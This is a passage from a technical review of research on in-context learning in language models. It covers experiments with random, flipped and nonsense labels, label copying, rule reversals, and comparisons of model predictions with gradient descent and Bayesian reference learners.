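The slope $\beta_1$ averaged 0.309 in their set-up, so each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. At that rate, going from all correct to half correct labels would lower accuracy by about 15 points, several times the average drop in the earlier study. The slope was 0.815 on a hate speech dataset and slightly negative on some others. Where it was below 0.1, the model usually performed poorly on the task anyway.

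Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers get an answer from the model. Min and colleagues' main results came from the "channel" method, which compares how probable the review is given each label, instead of how probable each label is given the review. Yoo and colleagues found this method less sensitive to wrong labels. They suggest a model predicting a whole review relies more on its general knowledge of language and less on the prompt.

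They also proposed measuring the harm from random labels as a share of what the examples contribute:

$$\frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{no examples}}}$$

If a model scores 50 percent without examples, 80 percent with correctly labeled examples and 71 percent with randomly labeled ones, the ratio is 0.3. Random labels remove 9 of the 30 points the model gained from correctly labeled examples.

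### Flipped and meaningless labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran the harsher tests on five families of models from OpenAI and Google, with 16 examples per label. On six two-label tasks, flipping every example's label cut the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, which means it gave the flipped answer on 77.5 percent of questions. Small models hardly changed their answers. No GPT-3 model, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell significantly below 50 percent accuracy.

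When the labels in the prompt's examples were replaced with "foo" and "bar", large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters but well above chance with 540 billion.

Wei and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override a label's usual meaning as they get larger. The PaLM results are the best evidence for this, since those models differ only in size. The results for OpenAI's models are harder to interpret, because the company had not published the size of text-davinci-002, and the largest GPT-3 model did not flip its predictions despite being very large.

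Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM models better at learning new labels but less likely to give familiar labels new meanings. It raised the smallest model's accuracy on meaningless labels by 9.6 points. On flipped labels, the tuned models' accuracy never fell below guessing, while ordinary PaLM's fell as low as 31 percent. The second effect probably depends on the kind of tuning, because text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions and readily followed flipped labels.

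Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and abstract labels on 16 datasets, in three families of models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Their abstract labels were mostly digits. Since a model may associate "0" with "negative", they randomly reassigned the digits to labels for every prompt.

Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as examples were added. With eight examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing. Accuracy with abstract labels rose steeply with both model size and number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. Small models could therefore recognise tasks, but only larger models could learn a mapping from inputs to labels. Most of the experiments by Min and colleagues used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, where the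 difference in accuracy between correct and random labels was small.

Recognition and learning may also hinder each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during training, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger. This resembles the competition between memory and context that Singh and colleagues saw in much smaller models.

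Pan and colleagues acknowledge that success with abstract labels could be an advanced form of recognition. A model that already distinguishes positive from negative reviews only has to attach the name "foo" to one of the two categories. If a model learned a distinction that was absent from its training data, that would be stronger evidence of learning from the prompt.

### A task that cannot be in the training data

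Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, built a task from private messages between two of the paper's authors. Each example gave a message and its writer, and the model had to predict who wrote a new message. The model might have already learned how to tell writers apart in general, but it could not have learned how these two wrote before seeing the examples. All the models except a small instruction-tuned one did better than guessing, and the LLaMA-2 models improved with more examples.

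Using private messages also avoids a problem with public datasets. SST-2, a set of film reviews used in several of these studies, dates from 2013, so a model may have seen its reviews and labels during training. A model that had memorised the correct labels would still give them when the labels in the prompt were random or flipped, which would look just like task recognition.

Kossen and colleagues then repeated the random-label experiment but measured the model's probabilities, which can change even when accuracy does not. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, random labels lowered the log-probability of the right answer on all nine tasks, for example by 0.51 nats on SST-2 and 0.80 nats on news topics.

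The damage grew with the number of examples and was generally greater in larger models. Min and colleagues had mostly used 16 examples, had tested only one model above 20 billion parameters, and had not looked at probabilities. Their conclusion that labels hardly matter was therefore roughly right for small models on tasks those models could barely do, but not in general. Their finding that examples also convey the format and the possible answers has held up much better.

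A user who sees only text can't read these probabilities. But if the service samples its answers at random, the user can estimate the probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each answer appears.

With flipped labels, the models often followed the new rule more than half the time, including some models that Wei and colleagues would have considered small. But they remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and this gap had stopped closing by the time the context was full. An instruction explaining the flip helped at first but not once there were many examples. The models learned the labels "A" and "B" more slowly than the usual labels but faster than flipped ones. Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples can't fully override what these models learned in training. None of the models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and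 their contexts were short by 2026 standards.

### Repetitions on newer models

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, six of them instruction-tuned. With eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5 percent on SST-2 with correct labels and 47.4 percent with flipped ones. Across eight tasks, its average was 79.3 percent with correct labels, 52.8 percent with flipped labels and 69.5 percent without examples.

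The study's "semantic override rate" is always zero, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and the two always differ. Krishna Kumar treats this zero as the main result and concludes from it that small models cannot flip their labels, but a model that flipped perfectly would also score zero. The share of SST-2 answers that matched the flipped label, 52.6 percent, is more informative. The examples had largely removed the labels' usual meaning without establishing the new one.

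Two details of the design made flipping difficult. First, eight examples are few compared with the 32 that Wei and colleagues used on two-label tasks, and the effect was still growing. On the sentiment tasks, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points after one flipped example and by more than 40 after eight. Second, the prompt began with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, which the flipped examples contradicted, so the test partly measured whether the model gave more weight to the instruction or to the examples.

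*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested transformers, state-space models, which carry information forward in a running summary instead of using attention, and hybrids of the two. When scored by the flipped labels, all the models improved as the number of examples increased, including two with little more than a billion parameters. Transformers improved the most. These results are compatible with Krishna Kumar's seemingly less optimistic ones, because a model scores better under flipped labels even if it only becomes less confident in the usual ones.

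Reversing the correct answers can also make a capable model score worse than an incapable one. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) had models answer "no" where "yes" was right and the reverse. Prompting did much worse than fine-tuning. But with fewer than ten examples, the fine-tuned models without examples in the prompt seemed to do better partly because they were close to guessing. A model that solves every problem but doesn't reverse its answers scores 0 percent, while one that guesses at random averages 50 percent. A score far below 50 percent is therefore evidence that the model can do the original task.

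The clearest change since 2023 is in small models. Flipped labels now strongly affect an 8-billion-parameter model's answers, even if the answers don't fully follow them. These repeat experiments used fairly small open models, so they are weak evidence about the largest commercial ones.

### When models copy the labels

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) examined label copying in six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The main task was to choose "dog" or "cat" for descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks". When all eight examples were labeled "cat", the models preferred "dog" for at most 12 percent of the dog descriptions, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the labels were balanced. Since 51 percent is about what guessing would give, the strongest evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, which fell from 86 percent to zero. It scored 42 percent when one of the eight examples was labeled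 "dog".

Liu then gave each example one of five nonsense words, such as "vex" or "orb", as its label. The models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2 percent on "dog". Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of the possible answers. This would explain why sentiment scores collapsed when Şahin and colleagues left the right label out of the examples.

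It's less clear that this is a failure. After eight lines that end in nonsense words, another nonsense word is a much more sensible prediction than "dog". The researcher may want a description of the animal, but the prompt doesn't indicate that.

Instruction-tuned models behaved similarly when given the prompt without chat formatting. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the chat format from its training cut the gap between balanced and one-sided labels to 18 points. The format mattered less in some other model families, but a result from a base model may still not carry over to a chat model.

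Even a single example can change the results. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested five models on three datasets for judging whether one text follows from another. In 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the model did best with an example labeled "entailment", meaning that the text does follow. Three of the four exceptions involved Mistral. A researcher who always uses the same example could easily mistake its effect for a difference between models.

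### A rule that reverses partway through

Kossen and colleagues also changed the labelling rule within a prompt. Some prompts had ordinary labels followed by an equal number of flipped ones, others had the flipped labels first, and others alternated the two. A learner that gave all examples equal weight would answer the same way regardless of order, but the models' answers tended to follow the more recent rule. Label experiments should therefore average over several orders of the examples.

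Favouring recent examples makes sense if the rule has changed, but it doesn't show whether the model has noticed the change. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) tested whether models notice, using a reversal-learning task adapted from neuroscience. Each session has four invented words, such as "baf" and "teq", and each word has a correct response, left or right, that earns $5 or $25. After 15 to 32 trials, all four correct responses reverse without warning.

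Nobody can anticipate the first trial after the switch. The informative trial comes when a different word first appears:

| Trial | Correct response | If the words are separate facts | If the words share one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "baf", before the switch | Left | Left | Left |
| "baf", first trial after it | Right | Left (wrong) | Left (wrong) |
| "teq", next trial (previously right) | Left | Right (wrong) | Left (correct) |

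A model that links the four words can get "teq" right without having seen it under the new rule. Because the words are invented and change between sessions, it can't have memorised the answers.

Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions on each of 11 open base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Average accuracy on the informative trial was 45 percent. Models that stored four separate facts should score near zero, so the contradiction apparently had some effect but seldom caused a full reversal. Accuracy on this trial was significantly above 50 percent in only 16.2 percent of sessions. Larger models passed more often, and the correlation between the pass rate and the logarithm of model size was 0.83.

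In the sessions that passed, accuracy rose to about 80 percent after a single contradiction, which Zeng and Wang compare with a similar recovery in people. However, they had selected those sessions for success on that same trial. A session with 10 to 16 blocks contains 9 to 15 switches, and passing the significance test requires 77 to 90 percent correct, so the selection alone nearly guarantees the 80 percent.

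Closed models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally passed more often than open ones, and people passed more often than the language models. The comparison with people is somewhat uneven. Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of 58 participants because their overall accuracy was below 80 percent. Someone who relearned each word separately would make about four errors per block, or 13 to 27 percent of trials, and could easily be excluded. Feedback also differed, because after an error people saw that they had earned nothing, while the open models read the correct response and its reward in the text whatever they had predicted.

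After fine-tuning on similar sequences with other invented words, the open models passed in 76.1 percent of sessions. Their low rate before fine-tuning therefore doesn't reflect a fixed limit of the architecture.

Some of the needed information also seemed to be present already. Even in failed sessions, a simple classifier could identify the current rule about 90 percent of the time from activations recorded before the next word appeared. But these activations came from correct trials throughout each block, so they don't show that the model represented the new rule immediately after the switch.

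### Failures that hide an ability

A model may fail because of how the researcher phrased the task. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for antonyms of the same words in different ways, and its accuracy varied by up to a factor of four. They found attention heads whose output, converted into words, names the task, for example "opposite" or "reverse". These heads were less active on prompts that failed. Boosting them corrected some wrong answers, so the model could do the task, but the wording had not activated the heads strongly enough. A researcher without access to the heads can at least try several wordings before concluding that the model lacks an ability.

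The right answer can also be present inside a model and then disappear. When Liu converted the middle-layer vectors of Llama-3.2-1B into predictions, the predictions favoured "dog" almost every time, even after eight examples with the label "cat". Three layers later, the predictions never favoured "dog" after those examples. When the examples had balanced labels, the preference for "dog" remained about half the time.

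Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied this problem with information that the model could get only from the prompt. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and generated a long list of words by moving at random from one square to a neighbouring one. As a model reads such a list, its vectors for neighbouring words become more alike. If $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise, the ratio

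$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}$$

falls as the vectors come to reflect the grid. This happened in most cases in the four open instruction-tuned models they tested, which had 4 to 27 billion parameters.

The models often failed to use the grid even when they had represented it. When the list stood at the start of their own reply, they could usually continue it with a valid neighbour. They often failed to do this when the same list was in the user's message, separated from the reply by a few formatting tokens, although their vectors reflected the grid equally well in both cases.

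A second test added examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it. The models reached about 40 percent accuracy on a four-by-four grid and did worse on most other versions. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75 percent, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The words' vectors reflected the grid less well in the examples of the rule than in the list. Someone who saw only the wrong answers might conclude that the models had learned nothing about the grid.

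Lepori and colleagues gave the same test to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller version of each, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. These models did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Reasoning did not consistently help. Limiting it made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse, but switching it off sometimes made Gemini 2.5 Flash much better. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

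The researchers did not have access to these models' activations, so they used further prompts to locate the failure. Both Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly when given the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind the list, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but the researchers didn't check whether the models knew where each word belonged. The models' errors therefore seem to come mainly from working out the grid and using it, and less from learning the rule.

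## Comparing a model's answers with a known learning rule

Changing the labels in a prompt can show whether a model uses them, but reveals little about how the model gets from the examples to an answer. To study this, researchers pick a learning rule whose predictions they can compute, such as least squares, gradient descent or Bayesian updating. They give the model and the rule the same examples and measure the gap between their predictions.

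### A Bayesian example with three observations

Suppose a source prints a string of As and Bs. Each letter is A with probability 0.8 under hypothesis 1 and 0.4 under hypothesis 2. A learner starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half, then sees A, A and B. After each letter, Bayesian updating multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that letter under that hypothesis, then rescales the two results so that they add up to 1. The predicted probability that the next letter is A is the average of 0.8 and 0.4, weighted by the updated probabilities of the two hypotheses.

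| Letters seen | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Probability that the next letter is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| A | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| A, A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| A, A, B | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

If a language model gives A a probability of 0.70 after the three letters, its answer is 0.07 away from the rule's. The model may be updating badly, or it may have started with a different prior (starting belief). A perfect Bayesian learner that began with a probability of 0.69 for hypothesis 1 would also answer 0.70. A single answer isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but a series of answers can help, because the learner with the different prior would have answered 0.68 before seeing any letters.

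### Gradient descent in small transformers

Developers train language models by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In-context learning does not change the weights, but a transformer could in principle apply the same kind of steps to a much smaller model that exists only in its activations.

Two groups, led by Ekin Akyürek and Johannes von Oswald, explored this idea in 2022. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, describe both studies. Each prompt gave some inputs $x_i$ with their values $y_i$ under a hidden linear function, and the transformer had to predict the value for a new input $x$. For a linear model with weights $W$ and squared error, one step of gradient descent on $N$ examples changes the weights by

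$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If $W$ starts at zero, the prediction after one step is

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

This sum has the same form as attention. The new input acts as the query, the example inputs act as keys, and the head adds up the examples' values, weighting each by how closely its key matches the query. Von Oswald's group wrote down weights that make one attention layer perform exactly this step, provided the layer omits softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into positive shares adding up to 1. Akyürek's longer construction needs several operations to take one step on one example.

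*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) cites work by Akyürek's group and von Oswald's group as evidence that transformers trained on random linear regression problems learn to implement gradient descent. Akyürek's group found gradient descent only in small models, while larger ones behaved more like least squares, which computes the best-fitting line directly. Von Oswald's group, however, maintained that larger models also use gradient descent, after first transforming the data.

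Such disagreements are hard to resolve from outputs alone, because different rules can give the same answer. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), where the first number is the input and the second is its value, least squares gives a slope of 2, and so does one step of gradient descent from zero with step size 0.4. For the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), least squares still gives 2, but the same gradient step gives 4. A researcher who used only prompts like the first set of examples could not tell which rule a model followed.

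Bayesian updating adds another candidate. If the prior for the slope is a normal distribution around zero and the noise is also normal, the Bayesian prediction uses the slope

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise divided by that of the prior. When there is little noise or a lot of data, $\lambda$ hardly matters and the result is almost the same as least squares. Repeated gradient steps of a suitable size also converge on the least-squares answer. On clean linear problems, all three rules can therefore fit a model's outputs well. Prompts with few examples, noisy values or unusually large inputs are more informative because the rules disagree on them. Even a perfect match on every prompt would leave the circuit unknown, as the two induction circuits that make the same predictions show.

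### The claim for pretrained language models

The regression transformers were trained only on regression problems. Shen and colleagues therefore distinguish what a transformer can simulate from what a model trained on ordinary text does.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the stronger claim for two ordinary language models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They argued that reading examples amounts to fine-tuning the model without changing its weights. If attention omits softmax, the example tokens $x'_i$ add the following to a head's output for a query $q$:

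$$\sum_i (W_V x'_i)\,(W_K x'_i)^\top q = \Delta W\, q$$

Here $W_K$ computes the keys and $W_V$ computes the information to copy. The examples thus have the same effect as a temporary change $\Delta W$ in the head's weights. But the algebra holds for any $W_K$ and $W_V$, so experiments are needed to show whether the change reduces an error as a gradient step does.

On six classification tasks, Dai and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples, shown once and in the same order. Prompting corrected 86 percent of the mistakes that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89 percent in the larger one. This overlap is weaker evidence that the two methods work alike than it may seem, because prompting worked much better overall, and a method that gets nearly every answer right will correct most of the mistakes that another method corrects, however it works. On the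 film reviews in SST-2, for example, the smaller model scored 70.5 percent without examples, 73.9 percent after fine-tuning and 92.7 percent with prompting.

They also measured the cosine similarity between the changes that prompting and fine-tuning made to each attention layer's output. This is 1 when the changes have the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. It averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, compared with about zero for random changes.

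Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in this measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output vector to length 1 before computing the changes. Suppose the original output is $z$, and prompting and fine-tuning add two unrelated random vectors, $r$ and $r'$, each $\sqrt 3$ times as long as $z$. Both results are then about twice as long as $z$, so after scaling, the changes are

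$$\frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{r'-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}$$

Both contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is 0.25, higher than either reported average. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

They then repeated the comparison with an untrained model, which cannot learn in context. On five of the datasets, the similarity of attention outputs averaged about 0.09 for both the trained and untrained models. On a corrected measure of attention scores, the trained model scored 0.22 against the untrained model's 0.15, but it scored higher on only three of the five datasets. Most of the similarity therefore seems to come from the architecture and the measure rather than from learned gradient descent.

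Deutch and colleagues also point out that the examples in a prompt can affect a layer only through the layers before it, whereas in fine-tuning the gradient for a layer also depends on the layers after it. They tried a version of gradient descent that updates each layer separately, using the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. This raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores. They could not rule out other reasons for the improvement, such as the larger updates that this version makes.

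Shen and colleagues compared outputs instead, using LLaMA-7B with up to eight examples. They listed the ten most probable next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning on the same examples. These two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts that gave the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning works badly with so little data, which may explain some of this gap. On news topics, fine-tuning reached 42 percent accuracy with eight examples and 69 percent with 512.

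Another argument against likening in-context learning to gradient descent is that the order of the examples often changes a prompted model's answer but makes no difference to ordinary gradient descent, which averages over all of them. Deutch and colleagues reply that this objection does not apply if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' work. However, Shen and colleagues tested two variants of gradient descent that depend on order and found both much less sensitive to it than prompting was.

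They also object that von Oswald's construction requires key and query matrices in which more than 99.99 percent of the entries are zero, unlike LLaMA's matrices. This objection is less persuasive because a model can do the same computation without those zeros if it stores the information along different directions in its vectors.

The tests are evidence against the idea that prompting imitates fine-tuning of the whole model. They provide much weaker evidence about gradient descent on a small model inside the activations, which the regression studies examined. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning the value matrix of a single layer and again found a gap, but nobody knows which part of LLaMA would hold such a small model, if it has one.

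### A test that does not require the prior

A gap from one Bayesian rule may only reflect a different prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, therefore looked for a property that holds for every prior, as long as the order of the observations doesn't matter. They used the martingale condition. Given the observations so far, the prediction for the next one must equal the prediction for any later one, averaged over everything that might come in between. If $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ are the observations so far, then for every value $z$ and every $k \geq 1$

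$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$$

In the example with letters, the learner gives A a probability of 0.72 after seeing A, A. If it imagines that the next letter is A, its prediction for the one after rises to 0.756, and if it imagines B, the prediction drops to 0.629. It considers these cases 72 and 28 percent likely, and

$$0.72 \times 0.756 + 0.28 \times 0.629 = 0.72$$

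Data that a learner generates itself can't teach it anything about the source. If a language model's predictions drift, on average, as it processes its own continuations, it violates the condition. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a model to fill in the rest. If the model's predictions drifted, the drug's apparent effect would change without any new evidence.

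The researchers tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In each experiment, they gave a model data from a known source and had it generate many continuations. They then checked whether its average prediction stayed constant, and whether a generated value was related to later changes, which it should not be. They ran the same checks on samples from a true Bayesian model for comparison.

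When given 50 zeros and ones and asked to generate 25 more, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three sources. Violations were more common when the models generated 100. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the condition in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also violated it in a task with short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

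Another test measured uncertainty. As a Bayesian learner sees more data, its estimates of the data's source should vary less from one continuation to another, and this variation should shrink at a known rate. The variation shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had little data. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closer to the expected rate.

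Long continuations are a harsh test because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1 percent chance of making an error at each step, about 63 percent of 100-step continuations will contain at least one error. Falck and colleagues therefore gave more weight to short continuations and removed outliers.

They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but the condition also assumes that order is irrelevant. A Bayesian learner that allows that the source may change over time can expect a trend and so violate the condition. Order usually matters in text, and Kossen and colleagues found that models favour recent examples. The results are good evidence that the models did not treat the data as independent draws from one fixed source, but they don't rule out Bayesian updating over a wider set of hypotheses.

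### An exact reference built from 86 million programs

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, did the same calculation as in the letter example, but with 86 million hypotheses instead of two. Their benchmark, F-ICL, uses a programming language called F, whose five instructions move along a row of bits, flip a bit or repeat a loop. They ran every valid program with up to 13 instructions. Their prior gives shorter programs more weight, and they adjusted it so that it doesn't favour zeros over ones.

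When a prompt shows some inputs and outputs, the reference discards every program that gets one of them wrong. If $w(b)$ is the total prior weight of the programs that behave in way $b$, the probability of output $s$ for a new input $x$ is

$$P(s \mid x, \text{examples}) = \frac{\sum_{b\ \text{consistent},\; b(x)=s} w(b)}{\sum_{b\ \text{consistent}} w(b)}$$

In the induction tasks, a model receives up to eight input-output pairs and must give the output for a new input. In the continuation tasks, the output appears one bit at a time, and the model must predict whether the next symbol is 0, 1 or the end.

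Ozelim and Zenil tested 105 serving configurations, counting a model separately for each provider that ran it and each precision it was compressed to. Open models ranged from 0.8 to 675 billion parameters, and the closed ones included GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. For 81 configurations of 46 models, they could also read the next-token probabilities. They compared these with the reference and scored the result on a scale they call fidelity. The worst possible predictor scores 0, the reference scores 1, and a predictor that gives equal probability to 0, 1 and end scores 0.5.

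Of the 46 models, 45 scored below 0.5, which means they were farther from the reference than the random keystrokes were. The exception, gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.51.

| Predictor | Fidelity | Correct answers after eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.00 | 100% |
| Overall frequency of each output in the reference | 0.60 | – |
| Random keystrokes | 0.50 | – |
| Running count of which symbol follows which | 0.45 | – |
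| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.43 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.33 | 86% |

Models could choose the right answer most of the time and still assign quite different probabilities from the reference. On average, they answered 62 percent of induction queries correctly after eight examples, while the reference reached 98 percent after four. In 69 of the 81 configurations, the model was farther from the reference after one example than with none.

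Copying was again a common source of error. For models accessed through providers' servers, 41 percent of wrong answers exactly repeated an output from one of the examples, and the share rose to 70 percent after eight examples.

### Scale, accuracy and fidelity

Among 32 models with known parameter counts, larger models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.39). The correlation between size and fidelity was 0.10, which is not distinguishable from zero. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent interval is wide, from −0.26 to 0.43. It excludes a strong positive correlation but includes the 0.39 found for accuracy, so fidelity may still depend on size.

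Further training for instruction following lowered fidelity in both model families where Ozelim and Zenil could compare models before and after it. Fidelity fell from 0.47 to 0.39 in Ministral-3-14B and from 0.45 to 0.31 in Qwen3-30B. Newer OpenAI models also scored lower than the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

These rankings depend heavily on the symbol that marks the end of the output. It accounted for 89 percent of the divergence in the continuation tasks, and the way the researchers selected tasks distorts this part of the measurement. They took equal numbers of outputs of each length from three to eight, so no output could end after one or two bits. The reference still predicted that many would end there, with an average probability of 82 percent at one of these positions. A model that correctly predicted that the output would continue therefore diverged more from the reference. The researchers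 also measured only the choice between 0 and 1. By that measure, 69 of 80 configurations still did worse than random keystrokes, but the order of the models changed almost completely.

### Why the gap does not show irrationality

The prompt states that one fixed program produced the examples, but it doesn't mention F, the preference for short programs, the limit of 13 instructions or the selection of tasks. A model must therefore rely on its own prior about what a program is likely to do. As in the letter example, it could update perfectly from a different prior and still give answers far from the reference. Ozelim and Zenil make this point and propose an experiment in which some prompts would fully describe the machine and the prior.

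In the continuation tasks, 39 of the 80 configurations predicted better than the reference, so staying close to the reference was not the best way to predict these data. The reference had an average loss of 2.65 bits on the actual next symbol, compared with 1.59 for random keystrokes. It is optimal for programs drawn from its own prior, but the researchers had deliberately selected a different mix of programs.

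Changes of mind depend less on the prior. When the examples contain no errors, a new example never lowers the probability a Bayesian learner assigns to the true program, whatever prior it started with. The learner's preferred answer can still switch from right to wrong while several programs remain possible, but not once all of them agree on the answer. The reference learner switched from right to wrong 46 times, always recovering later, and from wrong to right 406 times. Across 98 configurations, the models switched from right to wrong 6,545 times and from wrong to right 13,702 times. They ended with a wrong answer on 24 percent of the tasks they had solved at some point. This looks like unstable learning, although a learner with a much broader set of hypotheses could also keep changing its answer for longer.

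### Learning functions from examples

Other studies use rules that are easier to interpret. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each model received up to 49 noisy points from a random function and had to predict the function's value at a new point. The functions came from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A formula called the kernel determines how smooth the functions are, and anyone who knows the kernel can compute the best possible prediction.

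The researchers drew 200 functions from each of four kernels, for inputs of one to four numbers. As the examples accumulated, the models' errors generally approached those of the best prediction and were well below the expected error of a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the value of the closest earlier input. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

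This is at most weak evidence against fuzzy induction, even though fuzzy induction is a kind of nearest-neighbour method, because the nearest-neighbour rule is easy to beat here. The paper gives the functions and the noise the same variance, 0.001. Even if an earlier input is identical to the new one, the copied value and the new value each have their own noise, so the error has a variance of 0.002. Always answering zero, the average of the functions, gives the same error variance. A head that averaged several similar examples could easily do better.

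Akata and colleagues also tested what kind of function the models were biased toward. They computed how probable the models' answers would be under different kernels, and the roughest kernel fitted best. But the rough kernel also fitted better when they ran the same analysis on a learner that assumed smooth functions, because that kernel allows a wider range of answers. After they corrected for this, smoother kernels sometimes fitted the models' answers better. The answers still fitted kernels in which nearby points are only weakly related, so the models seem to be biased toward functions that change quickly.

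### Learning formal languages from examples

A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, so researchers can generate new ones that no model has seen. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used formal languages to compare prompting with fine-tuning in 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They gave the models strings from a random grammar, without instructions, then tested whether the models assigned a higher probability to new valid strings than to strings with one rule-breaking edit. Scores ranged from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance.

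Fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, brought every model above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in a prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 models to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Prompting results also depended on which tokens stood for the grammar's symbols, and were worst with tokens that had hardly appeared in the model's training data. The choice of tokens would not affect a learner that used only the structure of the strings.

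Ghosh and colleagues also tested the link with gradient descent by measuring whether the same strings were hard to predict after prompting and after fine-tuning. The correlation was positive but tended to fall as the number of examples grew. If prompting involved the same learning as fine-tuning, one would not expect the correlation to fall as both improved.

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) used simpler languages. A machine with three internal states reads a string of letters and outputs 0 or 1 after each letter. The model sees 30 letters and the first 29 outputs, and must predict the last output. The paper mainly compares the model with an n-gram rule, which finds earlier occurrences of the last few symbols and predicts what usually followed them. The rule is close to what an induction head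 does, but it matches several symbols instead of one.

| Predictor | Correct last outputs |
|---|---|
| All three-state machines that fit the examples, by majority vote | 96.4% |
| Rule matching up to five previous symbols | 93.5% |
| Rule matching up to three previous symbols | 91.1% |
| Best language model (Qwen-2.5-7B) | 88.7% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% |

No model matched the rule that uses three previous symbols, even though transformers can implement such rules. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers tested GPT-5 on only 30 machines, so its score is uncertain by about 4 points either way.

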